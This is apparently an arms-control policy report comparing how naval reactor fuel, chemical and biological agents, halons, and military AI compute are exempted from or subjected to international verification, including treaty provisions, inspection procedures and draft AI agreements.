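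The method would not detect the removal of a small amount of uranium before loading. Taking 27 kg from a 500 kg core would remove about 5% of the uranium, far less than the twofold variation the navy could introduce by moving the detector. The method also could not confirm the presence of a core that had never run.

Parts of the technique have worked elsewhere. *Monitoring the Thermal Power of Nuclear Reactors* (2008) reports that a prototype detector could track whether a power reactor was running and how much heat it produced. Cogswell and Huber also cite a detector on a movable platform at a civilian reactor, and an experiment that detected antineutrinos after a reactor had shut down. But a large power reactor emits far more antineutrinos than a submarine in port. The submarine study's estimate of the background also rests partly on an untested assumption.

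The safeguards experts interviewed for *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of practical uses for neutrinos, saw no need for neutrino detectors at existing civilian reactors, and the study raised concerns about the detectors' cost. But inspectors at those reactors can count fuel assemblies as they enter and leave. Inspectors have a better reason to want detectors for submarines, although seals on the hatches would probably be cheaper.

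### Removal, storage and disposal

When workers remove used fuel, inspectors could attend, check the seals and follow the fuel into storage. If the fuel's shape was still secret, it could stay in a closed container until it reached a repository under safeguards. If the country reprocessed the fuel, inspectors would rely on seals and cameras until workers had dissolved it. Inspectors could then resume ordinary measurements, because dissolved fuel has no shape to keep secret.

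Used fuel is still worth inspecting because a reactor does not burn all the U-235 in it. Shea notes that uranium enriched to 93% will probably still be above 20% after use, which makes it HEU. A state with a reprocessing plant could recover this uranium.

To account for the fuel, inspectors would have to know how much uranium the reactor had consumed. Von Hippel calculates that a 150-megawatt reactor running at an average of 25% power splits about 14 kg of U-235 a year, or 140 kg over ten years. If inspectors knew the reactor's total energy output only to within 20%, their estimate could be off by 28 kg of U-235, which is more than one significant quantity.

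This conflicts with the antineutrino scheme, which deliberately hides the energy used on each patrol. The navy could instead disclose the total energy a core produced when it retires the core, since a ten-year total reveals little about any particular voyage. If inspectors could measure the U-235 left in the fuel, they could compare it with that total.

### Which methods have worked in practice?

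| Method | What it can confirm | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring uranium before it becomes fuel | Amount and enrichment | Routine in civilian plants |
| Seals, cameras and closed containers | Nobody has opened or removed an item | Routine in civilian plants, but not for naval fuel |
| Neutron readings while the power changes | A reactor is running | Routine at research reactors |
| Metal tabs beside the reactor | A reactor has produced energy | Proposed for submarines |
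| Zero-knowledge comparison | Two objects match | Experiments on methods for warheads |
| Antineutrino detection in port | A reactor has recently run | Detectors work at power reactors; submarine use only modelled |

Inspectors could use methods already in routine use to check uranium before it is made into fuel, check the seals on a reactor and confirm that the reactor works. The least developed step is measuring a finished core whose design is secret.

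Governments have not yet agreed to use any of these methods on a naval programme. In September 2025, the Australian Embassy in Vienna said Australia was still discussing with the IAEA how to facilitate "possible verification and monitoring activities".

### The FAS proposal and the standard protocol

Shea wrote his plan as a bargain for the 2020 NPT Review Conference. Countries without nuclear weapons would use only LEU in naval reactors and would not cite submarines as a reason to acquire enrichment technology. They would also accept checks from the fuel factory to the submarine. In return, countries with nuclear navies would convert from HEU to LEU and gradually place their naval uranium under safeguards. The United States and Britain would go first, then Russia and India, then China and France. Inspectors would eventually verify new cores in all six countries and put seals or metal tabs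 on their submarines.

Reddie and Goldblum are more doubtful about access to naval bases. They argue that earlier proposals underestimated how much inspectors could learn there, and that governments might more readily sign a less intrusive protocol. Their protocol would begin with natural uranium and enrichment, which they consider less sensitive. They consider fuel factories and used fuel moderately sensitive, so checks there would depend on each country's fuel and facilities. Naval bases are highly sensitive in their view, and inspections there could wait for better technology. Countries with and without nuclear weapons would negotiate the text in an IAEA committee.

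They took this approach from the additional protocol, which governments negotiated in the 1990s. Countries under full safeguards that adopt that protocol must accept all its measures, while nuclear-armed countries may choose which to accept. This flexibility helped governments reach an agreement, but it could weaken a naval protocol, because a nuclear-armed country might accept checks on enrichment and refuse them everywhere else.

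Reddie and Goldblum reasonably argue that checks on enrichment alone would greatly reduce the danger when a country makes its own HEU. Such checks would help much less when a country imports finished cores, as Australia plans to, or draws on old stocks, as the United States does, because the HEU has already left the enrichment plant.

Shea's plan is stricter in most respects, but it also has a gap for imported fuel. He would not require inspectors to verify fresh fuel if the supplier installed it and reported each fuelling to the IAEA. He assumes a supplier would not help its customer build a bomb. That is probably true of the United States and Britain, but other governments would have to trust the supplier's report of how much uranium it delivered. Shea would also forbid nuclear-armed states to help others acquire submarines that use HEU, so the AUKUS plan would break one of his main rules.

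I would expect either approach to work better for new programmes than for established navies, whose existing ships and stocks inspectors have never measured.

### Do lifetime cores make checking easier?

As the AUKUS partners argue, a welded core that lasts as long as its submarine is difficult to remove secretly. French submarines have hatches above the reactor, but later American and British designs do not, so workers must cut open the hull to reach the fuel. Few sites have the equipment to do this. Von Hippel suggests that satellites could monitor those sites, but he accepts that a government might improvise a secret one.

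The disadvantage is the long wait for another direct measurement. The IAEA aims to detect diversion within weeks or months, depending on the material. Naval cores often last ten years, and American and British ones are meant to last 30 to 40. Shea proposes that inspectors confirm that a reactor works soon after it starts, and again one-third and two-thirds of the way through the core's life. For a core that lasts 33 years, those visits would be 11 years apart. Checking the seals more often could shorten the gap, but it would not reveal an error in the original measurement.

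A dummy core would fail the first operating test, but a real core with 5% less uranium than declared might run for decades before anyone noticed. Inspectors need to measure a lifetime core before workers close it, then guard it closely until the reactor has run, because a fresh core isn't radioactive enough to deter someone from opening it.

Submarines that refuel every ten years give inspectors more chances to check the uranium, but each refuelling is also a chance to divert it. A core sealed for the submarine's lifetime is easier to guard once inspectors know what it contains, but that is harder to verify.

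### How much would LEU help?

If naval reactors were converted to low-enriched uranium (LEU), inspectors would still need to check the fuel, but a government that diverted it would have to enrich it further in secret before making a bomb, as Kuperman points out. Brazil and South Korea have both chosen LEU fuel.

The level of enrichment still matters. Under the standard formula for enrichment work, assuming the plant's waste contains 0.3% U-235, uranium at 19.75% has already received about 89% of the work needed to reach 93%, while uranium at 6% has received about 71%. A state starting with 6% fuel would therefore have roughly two and a half times as much work left as one starting with 19.75% fuel. It would also have to divert more than three times as much uranium to get the same amount of U-235.

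France shows that LEU can power an entire nuclear navy. Philippe and von Hippel wrote in 2016 that France had begun converting from HEU more than 30 years earlier. The Suffren-class submarines use fuel with an average enrichment below 6%. Their designers enlarged the core without making the reactor larger or heavier. France refuels its submarines every seven to ten years, during overhauls that they need anyway. In 2005, workers replaced the fuel of one older submarine, the *Améthyste*, in five days.

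China's example is less informative about the costs. Shea relies on unofficial sources for China's use of LEU, because the Chinese government rarely discusses its naval reactors.

### The US Navy's objections

The US Navy values lifetime cores because refuelling keeps submarines out of service. Harvey puts that time at roughly two years, but this includes a general overhaul, and the Navy's 1995 study attributed eight to ten extra months to refuelling. Philippe and von Hippel reply that hatches like those on French submarines would make the delay insignificant. The Navy has cited diving depth and quietness as reasons to avoid hatches, but it already fits large hatches to some submarines for other purposes.

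Hatches would also make repairs easier. Philippe and von Hippel mention a Virginia-class submarine that had spent two years in dry dock because of a faulty weld near its reactor. Lifetime cores also do not always last as planned. In 2003, the head of the naval reactor programme warned Congress that faster journeys and more time at sea could substantially shorten the life of the Virginia-class cores.

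The Navy's second objection is size. Its 1995 study concluded that an LEU core with the same life would need three times the volume of an HEU core. The submarine would have to be about 1,000 tons heavier, with a hull about three feet wider. In 2016, the naval reactor programme described a denser LEU fuel enriched to 19.75%, which Philippe and von Hippel infer would need only twice the volume.

They doubt that this would require a larger hull. The hull is about 10 metres across, and they calculate from the size of the cask that carries used fuel that a present core can be no more than 1.2 metres high. Making the core 26% larger in each direction would double its volume (1.26³ ≈ 2) and add only about 0.3 metres to its height. Keeping the height the same and making the core 41% wider would also double its volume.

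This is a good reason to question the Navy's estimate, but not enough to refute it. A larger core may need a larger pressure vessel and more shielding, which is heavy, though a new submarine could accommodate these changes more easily than an existing class. Philippe and von Hippel also did not have access to the secret designs.

The third objection is cost. According to the 2016 plan, the two HEU cores for the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $1.5 billion, and LEU cores would cost 25 to 35% more, or an extra $375 to $525 million. The Navy expected LEU fuel to be harder to make and to require a separate production line. Philippe and von Hippel cannot assess how hard LEU fuel would be to make, but they see no need for a separate line, because the factory already seems to make different fuels in separate batches.

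They also point out that LEU would save about $30 million a year in security at the fuel factories. If the Navy's estimate is right, that is much less than the extra cost of the fuel. Eleven carriers that each use two sets of cores in 50 years need a new set about every 27 months on average, so LEU would add roughly $165 to $230 million a year to fuel costs for carriers alone. The case for conversion would then rest mainly on its security benefits.

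### The American research programme

Congress provided the first $5 million for research on LEU naval fuel in 2016. The naval reactor programme then proposed a 15-year project costing about $1 billion. If the tests succeeded, building a prototype reactor and a production line would take at least another ten years and several billion dollars. Probably only aircraft carriers would use the fuel, and work on their first LEU cores would begin in 2047.

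Philippe and von Hippel thought the government could save about a decade. Tests of the new fuel design had already begun with HEU, and because an LEU core would be larger, each part of its fuel would have to withstand only about half as much fission. The existing tests could therefore show early whether the design was good enough for LEU. Gardner (2017) reported for Reuters that two members of Congress had urged the Energy Department to move faster.

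The Navy remained unconvinced. Admiral James Caldwell, then head of the naval reactor programme, told a Senate hearing that "success would not be guaranteed", according to Defense Daily. The secretaries of the Navy and Energy wrote to congressional leaders that an LEU design would be "inherently less capable, more expensive", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Congress continued to support the research at the time.

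Supporters were still seeking money for the research in 2025. A proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee, would authorise another $40 million and require a report comparing the effect of larger LEU cores with that of recent increases in submarine length. The comparison is sensible because the Navy has already accepted longer Virginia-class boats to carry more missiles.

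The proposed sum is small compared with the naval reactor programme's request of $2.39 billion for the 2027 financial year (Congressional Research Service, *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, 2026). It is also well below the 2016 plan's average of about $67 million a year.

The Government Accountability Office reports that the United States has no fully domestic uranium enrichment capability, and that law and policy restrict the use of foreign uranium or technology for national security. The Navy will need a special enrichment plant once its reserve runs out, whether it uses HEU or 19.75% fuel, and the plant would have to use American technology because of these restrictions. Fuel closer to the French level would need only ordinary commercial enrichment, but it would make it harder to keep the reactor core small.

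## Which other treaties exempt military uses, and can those exemptions be checked?

Naval fuel is exempt from routine safeguards because of its use, and the rule sets no limit on how much material a state may withdraw. Other treaties make different exceptions for armed forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes. The Biological Weapons Convention lets them keep germs for defensive work. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also covers halons, the gases that put out fires in tanks and warplanes.

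### A tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons for all 193 of its parties. But masks and antidotes have to work against the real agents, so somebody must make some of those agents to test them. The strictest controls apply to Schedule 1, a list of nerve agents, blister agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* allows a state to make, hold or use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts that those purposes justify. A state may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year, whether by making the chemicals, importing them or taking them from old weapons stocks.

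One tonne is very little compared with an arsenal. Eight states declared 70,494 tonnes of the most dangerous category of chemical weapons, and the last of this stockpile was gone by July 2023, according to the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025). If all 193 parties each held a full tonne, their combined total would be less than 0.3% of that amount. But a tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, so the ceiling protects better against preparations for chemical warfare than against an assassination or a terrorist attack.

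The convention also limits where Schedule 1 chemicals are made. A state normally has to make them at a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and all vessels above 5 litres may total no more than 500 litres. Production lines may not run continuously. One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and research or medical sites may make up to 10 kg a year each. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year need not declare their production unless it is for protective purposes, so this rule is stricter for defence laboratories than for hospitals.

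A government must describe a new small-scale facility, including its equipment, at least 180 days before it opens. Each year the government declares what the facility plans to make. It later reports what the facility made, the ingredients it used, how much of each agent it consumed and for what purpose, and the most it stored at any one time. Inspectors can compare these figures, and would want an explanation if a facility reported making 2 kg of an agent but had used enough ingredients for 10 kg.

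The national ceiling also covers chemicals held outside the facility, so governments must track every holder. Britain does this through licences, which it issued to 11 organisations for medical, pharmaceutical or research work in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

At the end of 2024 there were 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries. Inspectors visited 11 of them that year and spent an average of about 21 inspector-days at each. They visited only 3% of the ordinary chemical plants open to inspection, for about 8 inspector-days each. Britain's small-scale facility is at Porton Down, a defence laboratory that inspectors have visited every two years since 2013. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in their 200 inspections of declared facilities in 2024, although 11 of the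 inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared sites. A party can also request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. Article IX, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the suspected state to permit it.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure. The accusing state names the site and explains its suspicion, and the host gets at least 12 hours' notice of the location. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. If the two sides still disagree about the site's boundary 72 hours after the inspectors reach the location, the host's boundary stands.

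The host must let the inspectors into the requested area within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Counting the minimum notice before they arrive, it could have five days to clean up. Inspectors may examine departing vehicles, but not people or private cars, so someone could carry out a small sample or a hard drive. Access is much faster at a site the state has already declared. The team must normally reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing before entry may last no more than three hours.

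Inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which means the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The host may also have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from a doorway.

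This compromise makes sense for chemistry, because inspectors can test a sample for nerve agent without learning the room's other secrets. It would work less well for AI, because inspectors would be there to examine the computers themselves.

No government had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, so nobody knows how well managed access works in a real one. The OPCW completed a trial inspection in the United States in 2001, and its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that it still prepares for real ones. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. A government that requests an inspection has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its intelligence sources. If inspectors then found nothing, the accused government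 could claim to be innocent.

The OPCW's staff "cannot initiate any investigation" themselves, the Director-General told the Executive Council in an October statement (OPCW, 2025). In practice, the organisation has handled shortfalls with milder methods, ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023).

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. That would have tested the procedure but might not have settled much. Under a separate decision, OPCW inspectors already had a right to "full and unfettered access" to every building at Barzah, a research centre that the coalition bombed. They detected a controlled chemical there in November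 2018, and six years later Syria had still not explained it to their satisfaction.

### Germs for defence

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A government may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and it decides for itself how much it needs. The convention sets no numerical limits on quantities or sites, and it has no inspectors. Its parties have agreed to exchange information each year, including on their defence programmes, but many do not send any, and nobody verifies what the others send.

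A ceiling would be harder to set for germs than for nerve agent. Bacteria multiply, so a laboratory with large fermenters could quickly turn one vial into a weapons stock. Limiting the amount in storage would do little to prevent this without a limit on the equipment too.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of the three governments that officially hold its text. But in the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation for vaccines and other medical products, and used it to build a very large biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no international body had the right to investigate at the site.

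Other governments learned the programme's scale mainly from defectors, starting with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. British and American experts visited several of the institutes in January 1991, but their hosts described the work as defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The defensive explanation was hard to disprove because researchers use many of the same germs, fermenters and test chambers for vaccines and for weapons. Quantities would have been better evidence, since testing a vaccine doesn't require tonnes of anthrax, but outsiders had no right to measure them. A numerical limit without inspections would probably have made little difference to a government willing to lie about the whole programme.

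Relying on declared purpose also makes it hard for an honest government to clear itself. In 2022 Russia complained to the UN Security Council that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories worked on public health. The Council did not adopt Russia's proposal for an investigation, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to examine the laboratories.

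Governments tried to add inspections in talks that ran from 1994 to 2001, according to IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

### Halons in tanks and warplanes

Halons can put out a fuel fire almost instantly at concentrations people can survive, which makes them useful in a tank or an aircraft. They also destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing them at the start of 1994, except for uses its parties accept as essential.

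A government must nominate each use it considers essential. According to a meeting report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), nominations are due at least six months before the parties meet for halons, and at least nine months before for other substances. An expert panel and its technical committee consult specialists and make a recommendation, and the parties then decide.

A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and has no feasible substitute. Even then, the parties allow new production only if the user has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce its needs, and existing or recycled stocks cannot meet what it still needs.

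In 1993 the parties decided that developed countries needed no new halon production for essential uses in 1994, because substitutes and recycled halon would be enough. Armed forces kept their halon fire-extinguishing systems and refilled them from halon banks, which are stores of gas recovered from older equipment. UNEP's *Report of the Fire Suppression Technical Options Committee* (2022) still covers military vehicles, aircraft and ships under "enduring uses". National rules can restrict how armed forces use the gas. The Government of Canada's *Federal Halocarbon Regulations, 2022* (2022), for example, require a permit to release it when testing the fire-extinguishing system in a military vehicle.

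The Montreal Protocol's experts can ask whether a military use is necessary and whether a substitute would work, questions the IAEA is not allowed to ask when a state withdraws naval fuel. The 2022 committee included a member from Sweden's defence procurement agency and consulted specialists from the US Army's ground vehicle centre. People with this background can tell whether a substitute would work in a tank, but they may sympathise with an army that wants to keep its halon.

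Checks on existing stocks are weaker. No international inspectors count the halon in military stores, so the committee has to estimate national and global holdings. UNEP (2022) compared the emissions in its model for one halon with separately derived estimates. Scientists can also measure these gases in the atmosphere, which makes large-scale production hard to hide. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, another banned gas, and later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

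### Where the limits held and where they failed

The chemical and ozone treaties each contain a second exemption that depends on purpose alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies from using it as a method of warfare. The Montreal Protocol does not limit the production of controlled chemicals for use as feedstock, which factories convert entirely into other products.

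| Exemption | Limit on quantity | Limit on place | Declaration | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals for protection | One tonne per country | Yes | Detailed, every year | Regular inspections |
| Tear gas for policing | None | None | Type of agent | No routine inspections |
| Germs for defence | None | None | Every year, but often missing | None |
| New halon for essential uses | Set by the parties | None | Nomination for each use | Expert panel and all parties |
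| Ozone-depleting feedstock | None | None | Yearly totals | No approval of each use |

Both of these looser exemptions have caused problems. By the end of 2024, 137 states had declared that they held riot control agents. That year, laboratories working for the OPCW found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil that Ukraine had collected from a trench, but the results did not show who had used it. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero accused Russia of using such agents on the battlefield. It cited a Ukrainian investigation whose methods the OPCW's staff had endorsed. Russia denies using the agents. Some of the gas exempted as feedstock escapes during production and use, and a 2022 meeting report from UNEP lists "exempted uses such as feedstocks" among the protocol's unfinished work.

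The one-tonne limit has a better record, but only at declared facilities. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and later amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and work on six more agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had raised were still unresolved. Inspectors gained better access after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell. In a July 2025 statement, the OPCW (2025) said it had "no doubt" that the old authorities had tried to mislead it. A UN briefing in March 2026 mentioned at least two more sites that Syria might have to declare (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports that 42 munitions were destroyed that August.

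Syria hid weapons work outside the declared system rather than abusing the allowance for protective research, so the one-tonne limit and the small-scale facility did not help. But inspectors could test its declarations, and the inconsistencies they found kept the case open for a decade.

A ceiling can also be too high to matter, because a nerve agent attack can need only a tiny amount. Britain accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, which Russia denies. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states with plans for Schedule 1 facilities. Russia is not among them, so routine inspectors have no such facility to visit there. That does not prove a false declaration, because a state may hold these chemicals without running a production facility. The parties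 added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 only after the 2018 attack, so before then even a perfect count of listed chemicals would have missed them.

Inspections also depend on money. Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241 industrial and laboratory sites a year, but in 2024 it inspected only 200. In November 2026 its Director-General asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December because member states still owed about a quarter of the year's budget, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

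These cases support limits on quantity and place, with declarations that outsiders can check. But the chemical and halon limits may have held partly because armed forces could easily meet their needs within them. Defence laboratories need little nerve agent, and recycled halon met the demand for fire protection. A submarine core of weapon-grade uranium holds enough for many bombs, so any limit that let a navy fuel even one such submarine would exempt more than one bomb's worth of material.

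## What do AI laws and draft AI agreements say about military and intelligence compute?

The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both exclude national defence, but neither limits how many chips anyone may make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, which could cap chip production, would cover armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the only concession to them would be gentler inspections.

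### Exclusions in existing AI law

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on the developers of many other systems. Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, including private contractors.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, a system sold for both military and civilian use is still covered. A military system is also covered if someone later uses it for civilian purposes or policing. But a developer that considers its system purely military does not have to notify a regulator, whereas a state that withdraws submarine fuel from safeguards has to notify the IAEA.

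The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes defence completely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A government also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Intelligence agencies therefore keep their other legal duties, but the convention gives outsiders no right to inspect the agencies' AI systems.

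These clauses suggest that governments will begin by asking to exempt their intelligence agencies as well as their armed forces from both the rules and the inspections. But the clauses also reflect the limited powers of the EU and the Council of Europe. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence from its work, so neither could easily have regulated armies even if its members had wanted it to. Governments that negotiate an arms control treaty directly don't face this restriction. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, binds defence ministries.

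The wording would also work poorly for chips. A targeting system stays exclusively military as long as nobody sells it or uses it for anything else, but the chips that run it can be switched to other work overnight.

### Military chips under the draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban all parties from developing artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and either Council member could veto its decisions.

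Article V would require each party to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a facility it has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit above which the draft bans training. The rule depends on what the chips can do, regardless of their owner or current use, so it would cover a navy's weather-forecasting computer if it were large enough and the navy could configure it for AI.

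Within 120 days, each party would submit a register of these clusters, with the location, type and quantity of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The technical body would have to approve the move, but a government could make an emergency transfer for security reasons and report it as soon as practicable. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. That would be difficult if the cluster were on a warship at sea, which the draft would cover if it carried more than 16 H100-equivalents.

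Under Article X, the technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Each would therefore get a list of the other's military clusters, and both would get the lists of all other parties.

The production cap is in Article VI. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared cluster. Under paragraph 7, the Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". These limits should let users replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved purposes, while preventing a stockpile that would make breakout faster. The paragraph gives no number and does not divide the total among countries or users.

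Armed forces would therefore have no reserved share. But the Council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a cap unless it allowed more chips for its armed forces.

Military training runs would face the same limits as civilian ones. For any run above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The owner would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to the training code and data. If the US Navy wanted to train a large system on secret sonar recordings, a Chinese inspector could withhold permission.

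Scher and colleagues expect some training data to be classified. They would log access to it and forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices. But if the owner withheld too much, the technical body could reject the training run.

Article IV allows exceptions. The technical body may authorise training for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP if the body oversees the work. The list does not mention armed forces. A narrow military system, such as one that plans deliveries of spare parts, might qualify as safe, but either Council member could veto the exception.

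### Softer inspection for sensitive sites

Article VII would normally require continuous checks on how each declared cluster uses its chips. The technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic, and it could rerun declared computations.

Paragraph 5 allows different methods at different sites, depending on how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. Scher and colleagues explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some of their large data centres may be used for work unrelated to AI. They still think it is necessary to verify that these sites are not being used for dangerous AI work.

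Under an Article 14 arrangement for submarine fuel, routine safeguards lapse while the fuel is in military use, and paragraph 14 does not itself require any replacement. Under the AI draft, checks would instead continue by different methods. Paragraph 5 of the draft softens only the monitoring of chips, so a large training run would still need American and Chinese approval.

The less intrusive methods are among the least developed. Scher and colleagues expect that chip owners could bypass remote monitoring today by exploiting security flaws. Until the technology improves, they think inspectors would probably have to stay on site or the owners would have to switch the chips off. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop good chip security features for situations where a capable government might covertly try to defeat them.

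Paragraph 3 requires a party to switch off chips whenever the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. A defence ministry that refused to admit foreign inspectors in the first few years might therefore have to shut down its own computers. I doubt any major military power would accept this, so in practice the paragraph on sensitive sites would pressure inspectors to accept weaker evidence.

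Scher and colleagues worry that unequal methods "might hurt the viability of the agreement if it is viewed as unfair". They do not say who might object, but a company could complain if it had to admit resident inspectors while a defence contractor did not. Countries outside the Council would have a stronger complaint, because only Council members could veto the technical body's choice of methods.

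The rules for challenge inspections add to this inequality. If a party suspected secret AI work at an undeclared site, the Council would have to agree by consensus before anyone could inspect it. The draft does not exclude the accused country from that decision, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own military base, while India or France could do so only if it joined the Council. This veto could give American and Chinese forces much of the benefit of an exemption, although the agreement has no written exemption for them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the governing council vote against it.

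### Other proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a plan limited to civilian systems. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation of AI met agreed standards. Certified countries could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries and to sell those countries specialised chips.

One of their models is civil aviation, whose main treaty also excludes military aircraft. That treaty still forbids military aircraft to fly over another country without permission, but an AI system could do damage abroad without anyone's consent. A certified country could also buy chips for civilian use and pass them to its armed forces, unless certification included checks on where the chips went.

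Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that an international agency found to meet its safeguards could import large quantities of advanced AI chips. Suppliers would record transfers in a registry that tracked each chip from manufacture to destruction.

The threat to withhold chips would work best against importers. It would have much less effect on the US armed forces, because American companies design most of the chips and American allies make them. Belfield also expects regulators to concentrate on five to ten very large companies. A government might satisfy the agency that those companies were complying while its army ran a separate project, so the safeguards would have to cover government projects explicitly.

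Belfield accepts that critics might see the agreement, like the NPT, as unfairly allowing some countries a dangerous capability while denying it to others. He says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are large chip importers, might resent limits on their access. Exempting the supplier countries' armed forces would strengthen that criticism, because those countries would be excusing themselves from some of the conditions they set.

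*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could stop any training run above an agreed size. It would combine quotas on chip production with export controls, tracking and limits built into the hardware. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working at full capacity unless its owner obtained a new licence. Large clusters could also be shut down remotely or automatically if they exceeded a threshold. A defence ministry would have good reason to refuse both measures, since a rival with influence over the licences might be able to disable the ministry's computers during a war. The plan would let authorised actors operate large clusters, and armed forces would probably seek that authorisation.

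Two studies from 2025 focus on verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, better known by the "six layers of verification" in its subtitle. Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* for a research group at Oxford. Koopmanschap and Barten found that both include resident inspectors, cameras, monitoring devices on and around the chips, and challenge inspections. Neither includes a production cap.

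Three of the six layers rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. These layers would probably be weaker at a military site, where a whistleblower might face prosecution for revealing secrets. The monitoring devices would have to make up for this, but engineers have not yet built or tested many of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into 34 categories, none of which is an exemption for armed forces. They do not discuss military compute separately, and they leave disputes over sovereignty out of their analysis. But they start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement must be under some form of control. That principle is hard to reconcile with an exemption from inspection, because an exempt military data centre of that size would remain a gap however well inspectors monitored everyone else.

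The table compares the clauses and plans that address military or sensitive use directly with the rule for submarine fuel.

| Law or plan | Are military users exempt from the rules? | Are they exempt from inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes for defence; governments may choose for national security | It has no inspections |
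| Trager and colleagues' civilian plan | Yes | Yes |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | No | No, but methods may be gentler |
| Article 14 for submarine fuel | No, the ban on nuclear weapons still applies | Yes, from routine safeguards |

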